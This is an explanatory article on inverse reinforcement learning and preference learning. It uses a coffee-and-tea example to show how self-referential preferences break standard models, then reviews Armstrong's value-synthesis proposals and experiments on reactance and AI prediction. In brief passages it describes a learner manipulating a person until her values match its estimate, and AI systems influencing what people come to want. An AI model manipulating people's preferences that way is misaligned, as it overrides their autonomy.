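# Self-referential preferences as an obstacle to inverse reinforcement learning

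## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about the person it learns from?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal, in the form of a numerical score, and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL goes in the opposite direction: it starts with a record of behaviour and searches for the score that the behaviour appears to pursue. The system that does the inferring is the learner, and the human whose preferences it infers is the person. (Many technical papers write "expert" for the person.)

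Engineers want such methods because good scores are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of traffic, but must also tune terms that keep it a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind. Recordings of real drivers already show how people balance these goals. The survey describes an early success in which researchers used recorded flights to recover an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used those preferences to train a remote-controlled helicopter.

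IRL also attracted people who worry about AI safety. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that humans often state their objectives wrongly. A machine that could infer objectives from behavior would depend less on anyone stating them well. How well this can work depends on what the method assumes about the person. Most versions assume that her wants concern the world and that the learner is not among the things she cares about.

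### States, actions, policies and rewards

Suppose Ana makes one hot drink every morning. She has a kettle, which always gives her tea, and an old coffee machine, which works three mornings out of four and otherwise leaves her with an empty cup. The *states* are the possible situations, here an empty cup, a cup of tea or a cup of coffee. The *actions* are the things she can do, here boil the kettle or start the coffee machine. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. A *reward function* gives each state, or each pair of state and action, a number for how much she wants it. Let coffee be worth 4 to Ana, tea 2 and an empty cup 0.

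The value of an action is the reward it brings on average. Boiling the kettle has a value of 2, and pressing the button has a value of 3 (three quarters of 4). In longer tasks, the value also includes later rewards, usually multiplied by a discount factor so that more distant ones count for less. The states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, reward function and discount factor together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action, so the model cannot account for anything relevant that the state leaves out.

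### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Given measurements of a person's behaviour over time, measurements of what that person could perceive, and a model of the environment, the learner must determine the reward function that the person is optimizing. In the kitchen example, the learner has a model of how the kettle and the machine behave and a record of which one Ana uses, and it must recover the rewards of 4, 2 and 0.

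Inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover a person's preferences exactly from their behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and found that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. These include a reward of zero everywhere, since every action is optimal for someone who cares about nothing. Their algorithms use a heuristic to choose among the candidates, picking a reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible.

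Seven years later Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping all the candidates and attaching a probability to each. For that the learner needs a rule that links rewards to choices and leaves room for error. Theirs makes the chance of an action rise exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

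Here Q*(s, a) is the value, under reward function R, of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. This rule is called noisily rational choice, or Boltzmann rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most common choice model of its kind in machine learning and AI alignment. At β = 0, Ana chooses at random. Because the coffee machine is worth one point more to her than the kettle, she presses its button on 73% of mornings at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. As β grows without limit, the probability that she boils the kettle approaches zero.

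Bayes' rule then turns choices into evidence about rewards:

$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Suppose the learner assumes β is 1 and starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the button is worth one point more to Ana than the kettle and that it is worth one point less. Each coffee morning multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by e, about 2.7, and each tea morning divides them by e. After seven coffee mornings and three tea mornings, the odds are about 55 to 1.

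The multiplication is valid only if the person's policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change over time or in response to earlier actions and observations. Ramachandran and Amir state this assumption explicitly. Each morning's choice is then a new draw from the same rule. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) relax a different part of the model by treating β as unknown, so that the learner estimates how reliably the person chooses as well as what she wants. They report accurate recovery of preferences even from simulated people who sometimes act against their own interests. They also assume a stationary, noisily rational policy.

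Random noise is too generous a model of human error, because real mistakes are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore model a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the *planner*. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. The learner observes only the resulting policy, p(R). Noisy rationality is one possible planner, and a planner that overweights the next five minutes is another. Ana's fondness for the button fits a competent planner paired with a love of coffee, but it also fits a planner that always picks the worst option paired with a hatred of coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot determine which pair is correct, so every IRL method has to assume something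 about p before it can learn anything about R.

### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations are not always available: nobody can show a many-jointed robot how to do a backflip by doing one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces them with judgements. In the experiments of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, contractors looked at pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and marked the one they preferred. A neural network fitted a reward function to those marks while the robot or game-playing program trained against the current estimate, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a backflip. The link between rewards and marks is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference in their rewards:

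$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to chess's Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the canonical basis for a reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) still includes it in the standard recipe for language models, which is to train the model on good example answers, fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of answers, and then train the model to earn that reward. The formula is the noisily rational rule with two options and β set to 1, so an answer that is one point better is chosen 73% of the time, as in the coffee machine example.

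### A fixed reward and an outside observer

These formulas don't refer to the learner. The reward function takes states and actions as inputs, the planner takes the reward function, and the learner only applies Bayes' rule to the record afterwards. The formulas therefore assume that the reward is a fixed function of the world and that the learner observes that world from outside without disturbing what it measures.

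Researchers have often described both assumptions, usually in work that relaxes one of them. In classic IRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write, the person acts "in isolation as if no robot exists". Ten years later, in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) find the same restriction, that the usual learner can observe the person but not influence them. As for the reward, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing alignment techniques model human preferences with a single, static reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that aligning a system with such a function treats preferences as independent of the situation and of other people.

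The assumptions do no harm in many applications. Arora and Doshi say one attraction of IRL is that a machine can use recorded data to model others without intervening in what they do. A driver in an old traffic recording doesn't know that anyone will fit a reward function to her braking, and would have braked the same way if she had known. The assumptions cause problems when the person knows about the learner and has feelings about it.

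Suppose a learner observes Ana's kitchen for a hundred mornings without her knowledge, and she presses the button on 73 of them. The learner takes β to be 1, infers that the button is worth one point more to her than the kettle, and predicts her choices well from then on. Then someone connects the learner to a loudspeaker, and each morning, before she has touched anything, it tells her, "You will choose coffee." This is an *announcement*, meaning anything the learner communicates to the person about her preferences or future choices. Ana likes coffee as much as before, but she dislikes doing what a machine has just told her she will do, and this dislike takes two points off the value of pressing the button. The button is now worth 3 − 2 = 1 to her, against 2 for the kettle, so she has coffee on about 27 of the next hundred mornings.

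The beans, the machine's failure rate of one morning in four, and the taste of the tea have not changed. If a learner fits a reward function over drinks to only the second hundred mornings, it will conclude that Ana prefers tea by one point. If it fits all two hundred, it will find a hundred button presses and a hundred boiled kettles and conclude that she has no preference. If it acts on the first conclusion, and one morning stays silent and puts out the tea things, it will be making a mistake, because on a silent morning she wants coffee.

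A defender of the standard model can reply in two ways. The first is to treat Ana's defiance as a bias in the planner, so that she really wants coffee but the announcement makes her choose badly. This is sometimes right, since people do spite themselves. But if Ana also wants not to be told what she will do, then choosing tea after an announcement is not a mistake, and a learner that corrects for it overrides her. The second reply is to enlarge the state so that "coffee after an announcement" and "coffee in silence" have separate rewards. This keeps the mathematics, but the reward function now partly describes the learner's own conduct, which makes the learner part of the world it measures.

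Ana's wish is a *self-referential preference*, which is a preference whose content depends on what the learner believes, says or does about that person's preferences. Hers depends on what the learner says. Someone else might mind being predictable even to a learner that never speaks, and so care about what it believes. A third person might be annoyed that the learner had already started the coffee machine, because he wanted to choose for himself. We can test for such a preference by changing only the learner's belief, words or action concerning what the person wants, while keeping the drinks and everything the person knows about them the same. If the person's ranking of the options changes, the preference is self-referential.

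The test excludes several things that look similar. If the loudspeaker had said that the milk was off, Ana might also have switched drinks, but her reason would have been what she had learned about the milk. Teaching is a harder case, since a teacher's behaviour does depend on the learner. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people carried out a task differently when they meant to teach it than when they simply did it, and even standard IRL algorithms learned better from the teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a situation in which such behaviour is beneficial, as a game where the person and the robot both receive the person's reward but only the person knows what it is.

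In one of their examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot sees the result and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If the robot weren't involved, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot with nothing else to go on would infer from two staples that she prefers staples, without knowing how strongly, and make 90 of them. Those would be worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. She chooses with the robot's inference in mind, but she values only the paperclips and staples, and the reward parameters in the model stay fixed throughout. The same holds when the learner can physically affect what the person does. Mao and colleagues describe a robot that opens doors for a human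 walking through a maze. The robot's choice of door changes the route, but the human's reward in their model still depends on the state and on what both of them do, not on what the robot has concluded about the human.

Changes of taste are a different case. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who samples many genres before settling on thrillers. Her behaviour changes while her reward function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function itself change, and let the AI system influence it. In their example, a man wants never to see conspiracy theories until exposure to them makes him always want to see them. Ana might likewise come to prefer tea after a year of announcements and tea. If someone turned off the loudspeaker, she would stay with tea if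 her taste had changed, and go back to coffee if she had been objecting to the announcement.

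## Which preferences refer to the learner, and who raised the problem?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described objections like Ana's in 2018. He and Mindermann had already proved that we can't tell a person's wants from her mistakes by observing her behaviour unless we make further assumptions. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), he proposed a procedure, based on explicit assumptions of this kind, for turning one person's inconsistent values into a single reward function. Near the end, he admits that he doesn't know how to handle an urge he calls "You're not the boss of me!" He writes that many people would reject the reward function on principle, whatever it was. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), who ran a prize for work on AI alignment, awarded him $3,000 for this and other posts from the same months.

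### Weights and endorsements

Armstrong's procedure starts with statements that a person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". The learner gives each statement v a weight, w(v), from 0 to about 100, which measures how strongly the person holds it. The learner also assigns an endorsement, θ(v, x), from −1 to 1, which measures how far v supports or opposes x, where x is either a reward or another statement. To find how much a reward counts in the final reward function, the learner multiplies each statement's weight by its endorsement of that reward and adds up the results. If Ana holds "I like coffee" with a weight of 40, and its endorsement of a reward for drinking coffee is 1, the statement adds 40 to that reward's total.

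Some statements can only reduce the weight given to a reward. "I'm not worried about my weight" expresses disapproval of the reward for slimness but not a wish to be fat, so Armstrong lets it reduce that reward's weight to zero but no further.

Statements about other statements express *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to weigh them. One of Armstrong's examples is "short-term values are less important", which counts against liking bacon. A statement that endorses itself can make the weights inconsistent. If "this value deserves more weight" starts with a weight of 10 and fully endorses itself, its final weight W would have to equal 10 + W, which is impossible. Armstrong avoids this by setting every statement's endorsement of itself to zero.

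Statements can still refer to each other in a loop. Suppose Ana holds "my routines are fine as they are" with a weight of 40 and "I should try new things" with a weight of 60, and each completely disapproves of the other. To adjust either weight, the learner first needs the final value of the other. Armstrong breaks the loop by putting the statements in some order σ and letting each one respond only to those before it:

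$$W_\sigma(v) = \max\Big(0,\; w(v) + \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \theta(u,v)\, W_\sigma(u)\Big)$$

If routines come first, they keep their 40 and novelty falls to 60 − 40 = 20. If novelty comes first, it keeps its 60 and routines fall to zero, because 40 − 60 is negative. The learner averages the results over every possible order, which gives routines 20 and novelty 40. Armstrong offers this as a workable choice rather than a deep one, and tells readers who aren't interested in the mathematics to skip it.

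### A value about the answer

Averaging over orders deals with statements that refer to each other. But the statement behind "You're not the boss of me!" is "the procedure incorrectly computes my values", which refers to the final reward function. Every order produces a reward function, as does the average, and the person rejects whichever one results. If the learner changes it to allow for her objection, she rejects the new one for the same reason. Armstrong lets people endorse different procedures and mixes the procedures accordingly, but that doesn't help someone who objects to having a machine compute her values by any method.

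This fails Armstrong's standard. He calls a procedure adequate if it avoids outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and if any value she holds strongly has a strong influence on the result unless her other values strongly oppose it. A strong dislike of having a machine define her values should influence the result, but it doesn't favour any particular reward function.

Armstrong also describes the opposite wish, to agree with whatever the procedure computes. This wish arises because the procedure weighs a value by how strongly the person is likely to hold it later. If her weight will end up at either 0 or 10, with equal probability, the learner uses the average, 5. She will then disagree with the learner in either case, and she could reasonably want to avoid that. But the learner could also produce agreement by manipulating her until her own weight is 5, and Armstrong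 notes that she might find this dubious.

### The research agenda of 2019

In June 2019 Armstrong published a longer plan, his Research Agenda v0.9. It describes how to build a utility function (here, a score for whole courses of events) from many small judgements, such as preferring to see a film with a friend rather than alone. To prevent loops, it arranges meta-preferences in levels, so that each meta-preference refers only to preferences on lower levels.

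An earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, which had appeared by September 2016, shows why more than one level is useful. Many people would agree that their choice between two things shouldn't depend on a third they don't choose. Yet a polite dinner guest takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid looking greedy, so her choice depends on the larger piece she leaves behind. A higher-level preference can favor her manners over the general principle. In that post, higher-level preferences always override lower ones. The agenda relaxes this rule, so a vague wish to meet some formal standard need not override a strong love for a particular person.

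Section 4.5 of the agenda deals with self-referential preferences that don't fit into levels. Some are contradictions like those associated with the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed a mathematical sentence that in effect means "this sentence can't be proved". One example is the preference "count this preference only if you don't count it". A learner has no consistent choice if it must either count this preference or leave it out, but if it can count the preference to a degree x, it needs x = 1 − x and can settle on one half. Armstrong thinks the formal contradictions can be solved with some version of logical uncertainty, which means assigning probabilities to logical statements instead of calling each one true or false.

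He worries more about a practical problem, which is that people tend to reject values simply because someone has imposed them. He compares this to a preference for rejecting any utility function that any such process computes, and thinks almost everyone has it at least weakly. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (September 2019), he called it the biggest of the genuine problems with his plan. He described it as an informal Gödel statement that people make about their own preferences: "The best synthesis process is the one that wasn't used." He thinks there is nothing wrong with having this preference, but said he had no way to capture it in his system.

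More levels of meta-preference would probably not capture it either. An online exchange, *Partial solutions which likely do not work in the limit*, opens with the complaint that meta-preferences only move a conflict up a level, where many combinations of preferences and meta-preferences may be stable. The reply is that many of these combinations are good, so nobody has to find the single correct one. That is a fair answer for conflicts in general, but Armstrong's objector would reject even a good combination if a machine gave it to her. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) raises a concern closer to hers, that extra steps of reasoning about how to reason make an untrusted AI even less trustworthy.

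### Can the learner ignore the objection?

Armstrong suggested in 2018 that the problem might be smaller than it looks. If the person will object equally to every answer, the learner may as well ignore the objection, because subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change their order. The coffee machine is worth 3 to Ana and the kettle 2. Suppose the learner has to tell her which drink she prefers before making it, and being told lowers the value of either option by 2. Coffee is then worth 1 and tea 0, so she still prefers coffee by one point.

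The argument fails if the strength of Ana's objection depends on which drink the learner names. Ana might mind a correct diagnosis more than a wrong one because it makes her feel transparent. If she loses two points when the learner names coffee and half a point when it names tea, coffee is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and tea is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A learner that ignores her objection then gives her coffee, the worse option.

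It also fails if her objection depends on how the learner delivers its answer. The learner could ask Ana what she wants, or make the drink without comment. Suppose telling her what she wants loses two points, asking loses half a point and silence loses nothing. Coffee is the better drink in all three cases, but a learner that ignores her objection and keeps telling her needlessly loses two points every morning. Armstrong assumes that the learner has to give an answer, which rules out silence, but someone who objects equally to every announcement can still be content with a learner that makes none.

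Armstrong partly recognised this. He added that if people object more in some circumstances than in others, the learner can try to minimise their objections and trade them off against their other values. He later coined the term *gratification* for a preference about the details of a process rather than its outcome, such as wanting to win a game with one's own strategy, or to understand a piece of mathematics personally even if one already trusts the result. People accept somewhat worse outcomes to satisfy such preferences. He came to see the refusal of a computed utility function as a case of gratification, so he expected people to refuse less often if the process involved them more.

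There is some evidence that delivery matters. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports two experiments based on short written scenarios. When AI offered help in anticipation of a need, people consistently felt threatened, which made them less willing to accept the help and less likely to use AI in future. Even when the AI only responded to a need, people found its help more threatening than a human's. The experiments support the point only indirectly, because they tested hypothetical offers of help rather than statements about what someone wants. But a model that records only the help itself would miss the effect of who offered it and when.

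### Belief, announcement and action

In *Preferences over non-rewards*, Armstrong lists preferences that do not fit the pair of planner and reward function, (p, R), and most of them do not refer to a learner. For example, a religious believer wants to go on believing and avoids sceptical arguments. Someone enjoys roller coasters for a feeling of danger that she knows to be false. People react more to whether their situation is improving than to how good it is. These preferences would stay the same whatever a learner believed, said or did about them. The entry "You're not the boss of me!" describes people who resent a situation more if someone forced or manipulated them into it, and this preference does concern the learner if the learner is the one who did so.

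A self-referential preference may concern the learner's private beliefs, its announcements, or its part in bringing about an outcome, and the learner's options depend on which. A learner that keeps quiet avoids upsetting someone who minds only announcements. It may still upset someone who dislikes being known, or someone who wants to make her own coffee if it makes the coffee for her.

Privacy is a preference about the learner's beliefs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system can predict political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from innocuous-looking preferences about things like communication style. Someone who wants to keep such a fact to herself loses something as soon as the learner infers it. Much of the worry about privacy is about consequences, such as a leak to an employer, which a reward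 function over the world can represent. But if she would still mind even with a guarantee that the learner will never use or pass on what it has inferred, her preference is about the belief itself.

Wanting to be understood also concerns the learner's beliefs, but here the person wants the learner to know about her. Suppose Ana drinks coffee for the taste, but the learner has concluded that she needs the caffeine. In a kitchen without decaf, both explanations predict the same choices. Ana may still want the learner to know the real reason, even though she gets the same coffee either way. *New year, new research agenda post* allows for wishes like hers, with a plan to model humans in a way that reveals their "higher-order preferences about how we want to be modeled".

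People care what others think of them. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could use AI recommendations in a task before joining a video call. In the treatment group, 42 participants felt uncomfortable about the call and 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the recommendations, compared with 27 and 55 in the control group. However, the observer they worried about was a person, and someone might care about a stranger's opinion but not a machine's.

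Ana's defiance depends on what the learner announces. It is a *contrarian preference*, one that weakens when the learner predicts or announces that the person wants the option. A contrarian can also react to a prediction the learner hasn't announced. For example, a man who knows the learner has sealed its guess in an envelope may order tea just to make the guess wrong.

The wish for surprise also depends on what the learner announces, although the person doesn't mind the learner being right. Someone who wants a surprise birthday present hopes that the learner knows her taste perfectly and gives nothing away. She values the same present less if the learner has told her what it is or dropped enough hints for her to work it out. She has what economists call *belief-dependent utility*, which depends on someone's beliefs (here, her own about what the learner will do) as well as on what happens.

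A preference for choosing for oneself is about the learner's role in producing the outcome. If the learner starts the coffee machine before Ana comes downstairs, she gets the drink she would have chosen but loses the chance to choose it. Her preference is an example of *chooser-dependence*, which means valuing an outcome differently depending on who selected it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that personalization may reduce autonomy in this way, by removing chances to choose deliberately while appearing to serve the person's wishes. Some of Armstrong's gratifications are chooser-dependent, but others, like his enjoyment of avoiding the cracks between paving stones, don't involve a learner.

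One person can have several of these preferences at once, which helps explain why Armstrong found his own case so hard. If a machine tells someone "this is what you really prefer" and is about to act on it, she may mind that it has drawn a conclusion about her, that it has told her, and that it will now decide for her.

### Changing tastes, strategic answers and noise

A learner can change a person's preferences even if those preferences don't refer to it. Armstrong imagines a person who has never thought about liposuction. She comes to oppose it after a description that starts "lazy people can cheat by", but would have favoured it if the description had started "efficient people can optimise by". The wording creates her preference, but the preference is about liposuction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) formally models this kind of change by treating the person's preferences as part of the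 system's state. They develop in response to the AI's actions and to how designers have it present information and frame options. At any given moment, those preferences could still be entirely about something other than the AI, such as drinks.

A person's behaviour can also change while their preferences stay the same. In one version of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model, a person's choices gradually converge on the noisily rational rule, and they would do so even without the learner.

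Strategic answers are harder to tell apart from self-referential preferences, because the person giving them is thinking about the learner. A viewer tells a recommender that she hates thrillers because she has noticed that any sign of liking them fills her screen with nothing else. She wants a sensible mixture of films, and would have no reason to mislead the recommender if it reacted in proportion. Armstrong addresses this in the Future of Life Institute podcast by locating preferences in a person's internal model of the situation, in what she thinks of as the better option. People who lie generally know that what they are saying differs from that. He treats conformity similarly. Someone who professes a group's beliefs in order to stay in the group has an ordinary preference for belonging, and professes the beliefs as a means to it.

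Honest answers can shift as well. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether they could influence people to express their preferences in ways that better fit the learner's assumptions. Such influence may change someone's answers without changing what she wants.

Finally, some of the variation in people's choices is noise. Ana sometimes makes tea on mornings without an announcement too, so a single cup of tea after an announcement is weak evidence of defiance. She makes tea with probability 73% if the announcement puts her off as described earlier and 27% if she doesn't care about it, so one cup multiplies the odds that she is defiant by only about 2.7.

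Even a consistent pattern of refusals can have another cause. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people who rated their own expertise highly grew less willing to accept advice from an AI that always gave it, and the decline was smaller when the AI sometimes abstained. The results count against the plausible explanation that disagreement irritated them. Although the always-advising AI disagreed with participants more often in the first phase (about three times on average, compared with once for the AI that sometimes abstained), among the self-rated experts who used it, those it disagreed with less often showed the larger decline.

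## Do people behave differently when a machine predicts or learns from them?

Researchers have run experiments that put real people in positions similar to Ana's. Participants choose between options after learning that a machine can predict them, will learn from them or is observing them. Many choose differently as a result, but a learner that detects the difference still has to infer the reason.

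Suppose Ana makes tea after the loudspeaker has announced that she will make coffee. The announcement may have made her want coffee less, in which case the learner has to treat announcements as something she cares about. Or she may want coffee as much as before but reason differently about it, for example because she takes the prediction as a sign that she is becoming dependent on caffeine. Her reward function can then stay as it was, but the learner's model of her planner needs correcting. Or she may be trying to influence the learner, perhaps so that it orders more tea for her guests. In that case, her choice is better evidence of what she hopes the learner will do than of what she likes to drink.

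### Acting against a prediction

Rom Schrift, Klaus Wertenbroch, Quentin André and Douglas Frank ran the experiment closest to Ana's case and presented it at a symposium in Munich in 2017 as *Threatening free will*. André, Carmon and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Participants who believed that a computer program could predict their choices from their measured preferences chose options they liked less. Those who believed that the program could determine how consistent their choices were with their measured preferences kept to their favourites.

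The two groups believed almost the same thing about the program, so the word "predict" itself seems to have caused the difference in their choices. The researchers also asked people to rank the options from most to least preferred, and the program's ability to predict them made no difference to the rankings. If the prediction had changed how much people liked the options, their rankings should have changed too. Instead, they still ranked their favourite first but avoided it when they had to choose, as we would expect from a contrarian preference. Some participants may have been trying to make the program fail. But unless they expected to gain something from its failure, that is also a preference about the learner.

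The evidence is thin. André and colleagues, who include three of the experiment's four authors, report neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Autonomy Violations and the Coming AI Backlash*, an article for managers by Schrift, Wertenbroch and two colleagues, repeats the finding and adds that people felt less threatened by the word "consistent" than by "predictable". Neither account lets us estimate how common this kind of defiance is.

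Psychologists have a much older name for such resistance, *reactance*. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who lose a freedom, or feel that someone is threatening it, become motivated to get it back and often find the threatened option more attractive. In one of his examples, Mr Smith usually plays golf on Sundays but sometimes putters in his workshop. One Sunday Mrs Smith tells him he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house, and he finds that he would much rather be in the workshop.

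*Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) tested whether advice has a similar effect. In the first experiment, 130 students read about four granola bars. Bar C beat bar B on both taste and calories, and bar A beat bar D in the same way, so almost everyone chose A or C. Before choosing, each student read a recommendation for or against either B or C, from either *Health and Fitness* magazine or an ordinary shopper who had taken part in a taste test. When the magazine recommended C, 71% of students chose it, compared with 93% when the magazine recommended against it. The shopper's opinion made no significant difference.

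An expert's warning is evidence against a bar, so students who treated it as information should have chosen C less often. The second experiment, with 90 students, supports reactance more directly. Fitzsimons and Lehmann told half of them that they might later receive the bar they chose, and the other half that they might receive a bar picked at random. All the recommendations were for or against C. Among students warned against C, 95% chose it if their choice counted, compared with 44% if it did not. This fits Brehm's theory, since advice can't threaten a freedom that someone doesn't have. The students who defied the warning found choosing harder and less satisfying, but they were more confident that they had chosen correctly.

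Two further experiments measured how easily people feel reactance, using a questionnaire with items such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". The third experiment had 119 students. Among those who read a warning against bar C, 79% of the highly reactant students chose it, compared with 36% of the others. The fourth experiment replaced granola bars with cars and the health magazine with *Car and Driver*. Among its 99 students, 92% of the highly reactant ones chose the car that the magazine advised against, compared with about half of the others. How much students cared about the product made no detectable difference in either experiment.

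These effects are large, but the groups were small (about 16 students each in the first experiment), and none of the four designs included people who received no recommendation. Fitzsimons and Lehmann also relied on earlier tests of which options most people liked, rather than measuring each student's preferences beforehand. Later evidence supports the general theory. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) ran an online experiment about advice with 955 people and found that Brehm's account of how reactance unfolds fitted the data better than its logical alternatives.

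However, the experiments differ from Ana's case in two ways. The magazine's opinion was about a granola bar and used no information about the reader, so by the test given earlier the students' preferences weren't self-referential. The opinion also provoked students by contradicting what they wanted, whereas Ana's learner names the drink she already prefers. A student who likes C and reads a recommendation for it is a better comparison for both Ana and Mr Smith. In the second experiment, 65% of such students chose C when their choice counted and 75% when it did not. In the third and fourth, highly reactant students also followed a favourable recommendation slightly less often than the others. All three differences are in the direction that Mr Smith's behaviour would suggest, but none is statistically significant, and there is no such pattern in the number of bars students picked when they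 could have three. Fitzsimons and Lehmann thought that people might sometimes resist advice they agree with, and suggested studying this in future.

### Giving up a sure dollar

Other people adjust to a predictor instead of resisting it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied 1,305 people using versions of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about prediction that the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. In the main version, a participant can take both box A and box B, or only box B. Box A always contains $1. Before she chooses, an AI system supposedly predicts her choice, and box B contains $3 if the prediction is that she will take only box B, and nothing otherwise. She doesn't know the prediction, and her choice can't change what is in the box. Taking both boxes therefore always earns her $1 more than taking only box B, whether box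 B is full or empty.

In the comparison groups, a wheel or random generator determined the contents of box B. Another study used written scenarios with a similar structure, such as deciding whether to claim a free data coupon when a phone company may have reserved a discount for customers it expects to use little data. Each participant read three scenarios, one with an AI predictor, one with a human expert predictor and one with no predictor.

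| Study by Naito and Shirado | Participants | Gave up the sure gain, no predictor | Gave up the sure gain, AI predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: boxes | 200 | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| 2: boxes, no prior interaction | 601 in all | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| 2: boxes, after interacting with the system | (same study) | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| 3: written scenarios | 303 | 10.6% | 26.7% |

Pooling the first two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI predictor multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% CI 2.45 to 4.70). About 43% of the people who faced the AI gave up the dollar, for an average loss of 43 cents across everyone who faced it. That is 10.7% of the $4 each person could have had if the AI always predicted they would take only box B, and 42.9% of the $1 they could have had if it always predicted they would take both boxes.

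None of the AI systems actually predicted anything. In the interactive version of the second study, a chatbot instructed to make people feel understood talked with them briefly about themselves, then told them it knew what they would do. This made no detectable difference, as people who had only read the words "AI system" gave up the dollar about as often.

Naito and Shirado think that the predictor changed how people reasoned and left their preferences alone. Someone who reasons *causally* observes that her choice can't affect what is already in the box, so she takes both. Someone who reasons *evidentially* treats her choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. If she finds herself taking only box B, the AI probably expected that, and the box is probably full. Let p be the probability she gives to the AI's having predicted her correctly. By evidential reasoning, taking only box B has an expected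 value of 3p dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 1 + 3(1 − p). She should therefore leave the sure dollar when

$$3p > 1 + 3(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Naito and Shirado fitted several models to the choices in the second study. All except pure chance used the noisily rational rule with money as the reward, so those models assumed the same preferences but different reasoning. On a measure of predictive error, pure chance scored 830, causal reasoning 729, evidential reasoning 716 and a mixture of the two 713. Participants' answers afterwards were consistent with these results. People who took only box B often explained their choice by referring to the AI's prediction, and people in either group rarely said they simply preferred one option. Attitudes towards AI and beliefs about free will didn't predict who gave up the dollar. People who knew more about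 AI were more likely to give it up, which is evidence against the idea that people did so because they misunderstood the technology.

The explanation is incomplete. On average, people facing the AI thought it would predict their choice correctly about 62% or 63% of the time, which is below the two thirds at which evidential reasoning favours leaving the dollar. Those who left it were not significantly more confident in the AI than those who took both boxes. Naito and Shirado attribute the difference to how closely people connect what they expect to do with what they finally do. Each person made only one choice, so the researchers couldn't measure this individually and instead estimated one value for everyone who faced the AI and another for everyone who faced the random generator.

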